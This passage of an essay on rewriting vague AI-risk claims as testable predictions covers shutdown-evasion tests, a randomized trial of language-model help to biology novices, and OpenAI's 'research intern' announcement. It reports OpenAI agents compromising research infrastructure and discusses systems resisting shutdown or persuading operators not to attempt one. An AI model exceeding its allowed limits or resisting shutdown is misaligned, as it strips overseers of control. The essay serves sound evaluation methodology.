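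The hospital now knows what would prove the claim wrong, but the new claim no longer separates understanding an instruction from obeying it. A checker that understood every instruction but ignored one in ten would fail. The examiners can use the reserved test to partly separate the two, by describing an action and asking the checker whether that action would comply with the instruction. If the checker correctly answers "no" and then takes the action anyway, the failure is probably not one of understanding. The rewritten claim also does not cover conscious understanding, which was Searle's concern, or instructions from anyone outside the hospital.

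"A superintelligent system would escape human control" is harder, partly because "escape" has several meanings. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it temporarily shut down the service it used for training them. If "escape" means acting outside the limits that people set, those agents escaped. If it means carrying on after people try to stop them, nothing in that account suggests that they did. One possible rewrite uses the stricter sense:

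> This claim covers any system that outperforms the best human teams on at least 190 of 200 agreed tasks in science, business and programming, none of which involves resisting control. If the developer of such a system runs it with internet access for a year and carries out a full shutdown every month, the system will still be running somewhere 24 hours after at least one of those shutdowns.

The definition of the system doesn't mention escape, so the claim is not true by definition. A single system that met the threshold and stopped all twelve times would refute it. But nobody can run the test until somebody builds a system that meets the threshold.

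People who make the claim could therefore add a prediction that can be checked sooner. They might predict, for example, that through the end of 2028, each new flagship model from a given company will evade shutdown more often than the previous one in 1,000 trials on a sealed test network. This prediction could fail within a year or two. They also have to say beforehand what a failure would mean. If it wouldn't change their confidence in the main claim, the prediction isn't a test of that claim.

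The rewrite no longer counts a system as escaping if it persuades its developer never to attempt a shutdown, or if a country depends on it so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off. Many people who worry about losing control have these cases in mind. Each needs its own claim, such as a prediction about how often operators change their minds about a shutdown after talking to the system.

"The model cannot substantially help a novice" usually refers to dangerous biology. Researchers often call such help "uplift", but according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), organisations use that word in conflicting ways. A paper from the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute applies it to help for people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement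 of one model over another. So the rewrite should avoid "uplift" as well as "substantially":

> In a trial of 1,000 adults with almost no laboratory experience, half will have the internet and this version of the model with its safety filters off, and half will have the internet alone. Access to the model will not double the share of people who complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks within eight weeks.

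The trial gives an estimate, with a 95% interval, of how many times higher the completion rate is with the model. The claim has failed if the whole interval is above 2, and has survived a serious test if the whole interval is below 2. If the interval includes 2, the trial was too small to tell, and nobody should report it as reassurance. Testing the claim this way replaces "cannot" with "did not, in these eight weeks". The trial doesn't cover someone who spends two years on the task, or who has to obtain the materials in secret.

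### A claim that researchers put at risk

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models of the time. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working with harmless materials on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

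Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They had planned for 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the group with the models. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The results were 6.6% (5 of 76 people) and 5.2% (4 of 77).

The prediction of a large benefit clearly failed. A standard calculation from these counts puts the effect of the models between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7, which rules out the planned rise of nearly 22 points. The ratio is much less certain. Hong and colleagues calculate that the completion rate with the models could be anything from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them. The same nine successes therefore support the claim that the models do not add ten percentage points, but leave open whether they double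 the rate. Anyone who reads the trial as showing that models do or don't "substantially" help has to say whether they mean a ten-point rise or a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With completion rates this low, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the models made no difference. The rewritten claim therefore specifies 1,000 people.

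After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that access to the models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, and participants with the models also tended to get further through each task. But the interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and the researchers chose this analysis only after the main result proved uninformative, so it didn't test a prediction made in advance. The estimate would be a good prediction to test in the next trial.

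The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original value, because they had given participants too little material to reach it, and switched to a statistical test that suits small counts. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used the models, and applied them equally to both groups. These precautions can stop researchers from choosing a revision because it saves the claim.

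They did less well at keeping the tested system constant. Participants with the models gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, when those came out, whereas the 2026 guidelines for such trials recommend keeping to one version. The additions probably made little difference here, but the result describes a changing set of models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

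### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached this goal. It defined a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, and that can manage some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

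The goal had a date, which many forecasts about AI lack. But OpenAI's definition doesn't say what share of the tasks the system has to complete or how much help it may have. On the weakest reading, completing a single task of a few days would be enough. On a stronger reading, the system has to complete most such tasks with little help. OpenAI's own data give some reason to doubt that its agents can do this, because even on tasks of four to eight hours, over half of their successes in a six-month period involved at least one human intervention. But anyone defending the announcement could still say that those tasks were not "well-defined".

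OpenAI also produced the evidence, using an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the true success rate is lower than the reported one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The announcement could still be true, as Aguilera Briones would point out, but nobody outside the company was in a position to report a failure.

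The announcement says that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek explains, this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number measures running time, so an agent that spent all night failing at a task would raise it.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, used a different test in July 2026, when he told a reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks (The Information, *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*). Comparing the system with an actual intern is closer to what "intern" suggests to most people, and the claim would be easy to test. OpenAI could give the same 100 tasks to interns and to the system, and ask researchers who didn't know which was which to choose the better result each time. If they preferred the interns' work on more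 than half of the tasks, that would be evidence against Brown's claim. The test would still leave out one purpose of an internship, since companies also take on interns to train them as future researchers.

OpenAI may well have built something useful, and its statement is probably true on the weakest reading, but the statement had little risk of being proved false. The company can do better with its next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It still has time to publish the tasks, the success rate and the permitted amount of human help, and to let someone outside the company grade the results.

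### What precise definitions leave out

Each of the rewritten claims lost something that mattered. People who worry about AI may object that they fear an engineered plague or a permanent loss of human control, and that no trial with harmless tasks or sealed networks measures those things. This objection is partly right. A developer might also pass the precise test, announce that its model is safe and stop looking for other dangers.

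It helps to publish the result with a list of what the rewrite leaves out, and to write further claims for the omissions that matter most. The novice trial leaves out people with some training, for example, so somebody should run one with biology students. Keeping the claim vague doesn't solve the problem, because if "substantially help" has no agreed meaning, a developer can call any result reassuring while a critic calls the same result alarming.

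Developers may also train their models to meet a published definition without making them safer. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a reason to keep the reserved test secret until examiners use it and to replace it afterwards.

The objection is strongest when waiting for a clear verdict would be dangerous. Aguilera Briones designed the framework for public verdicts, and acknowledges that a definition meant to trigger early protection should allow more false alarms. The same claim can have one threshold for a public verdict and another for early protection. A hospital might reject the claim that its checker follows 95% of instructions only after 63 failures in 1,000, but switch the checker off after the first fatal mistake, even though a single mistake is consistent with a 95% success rate.
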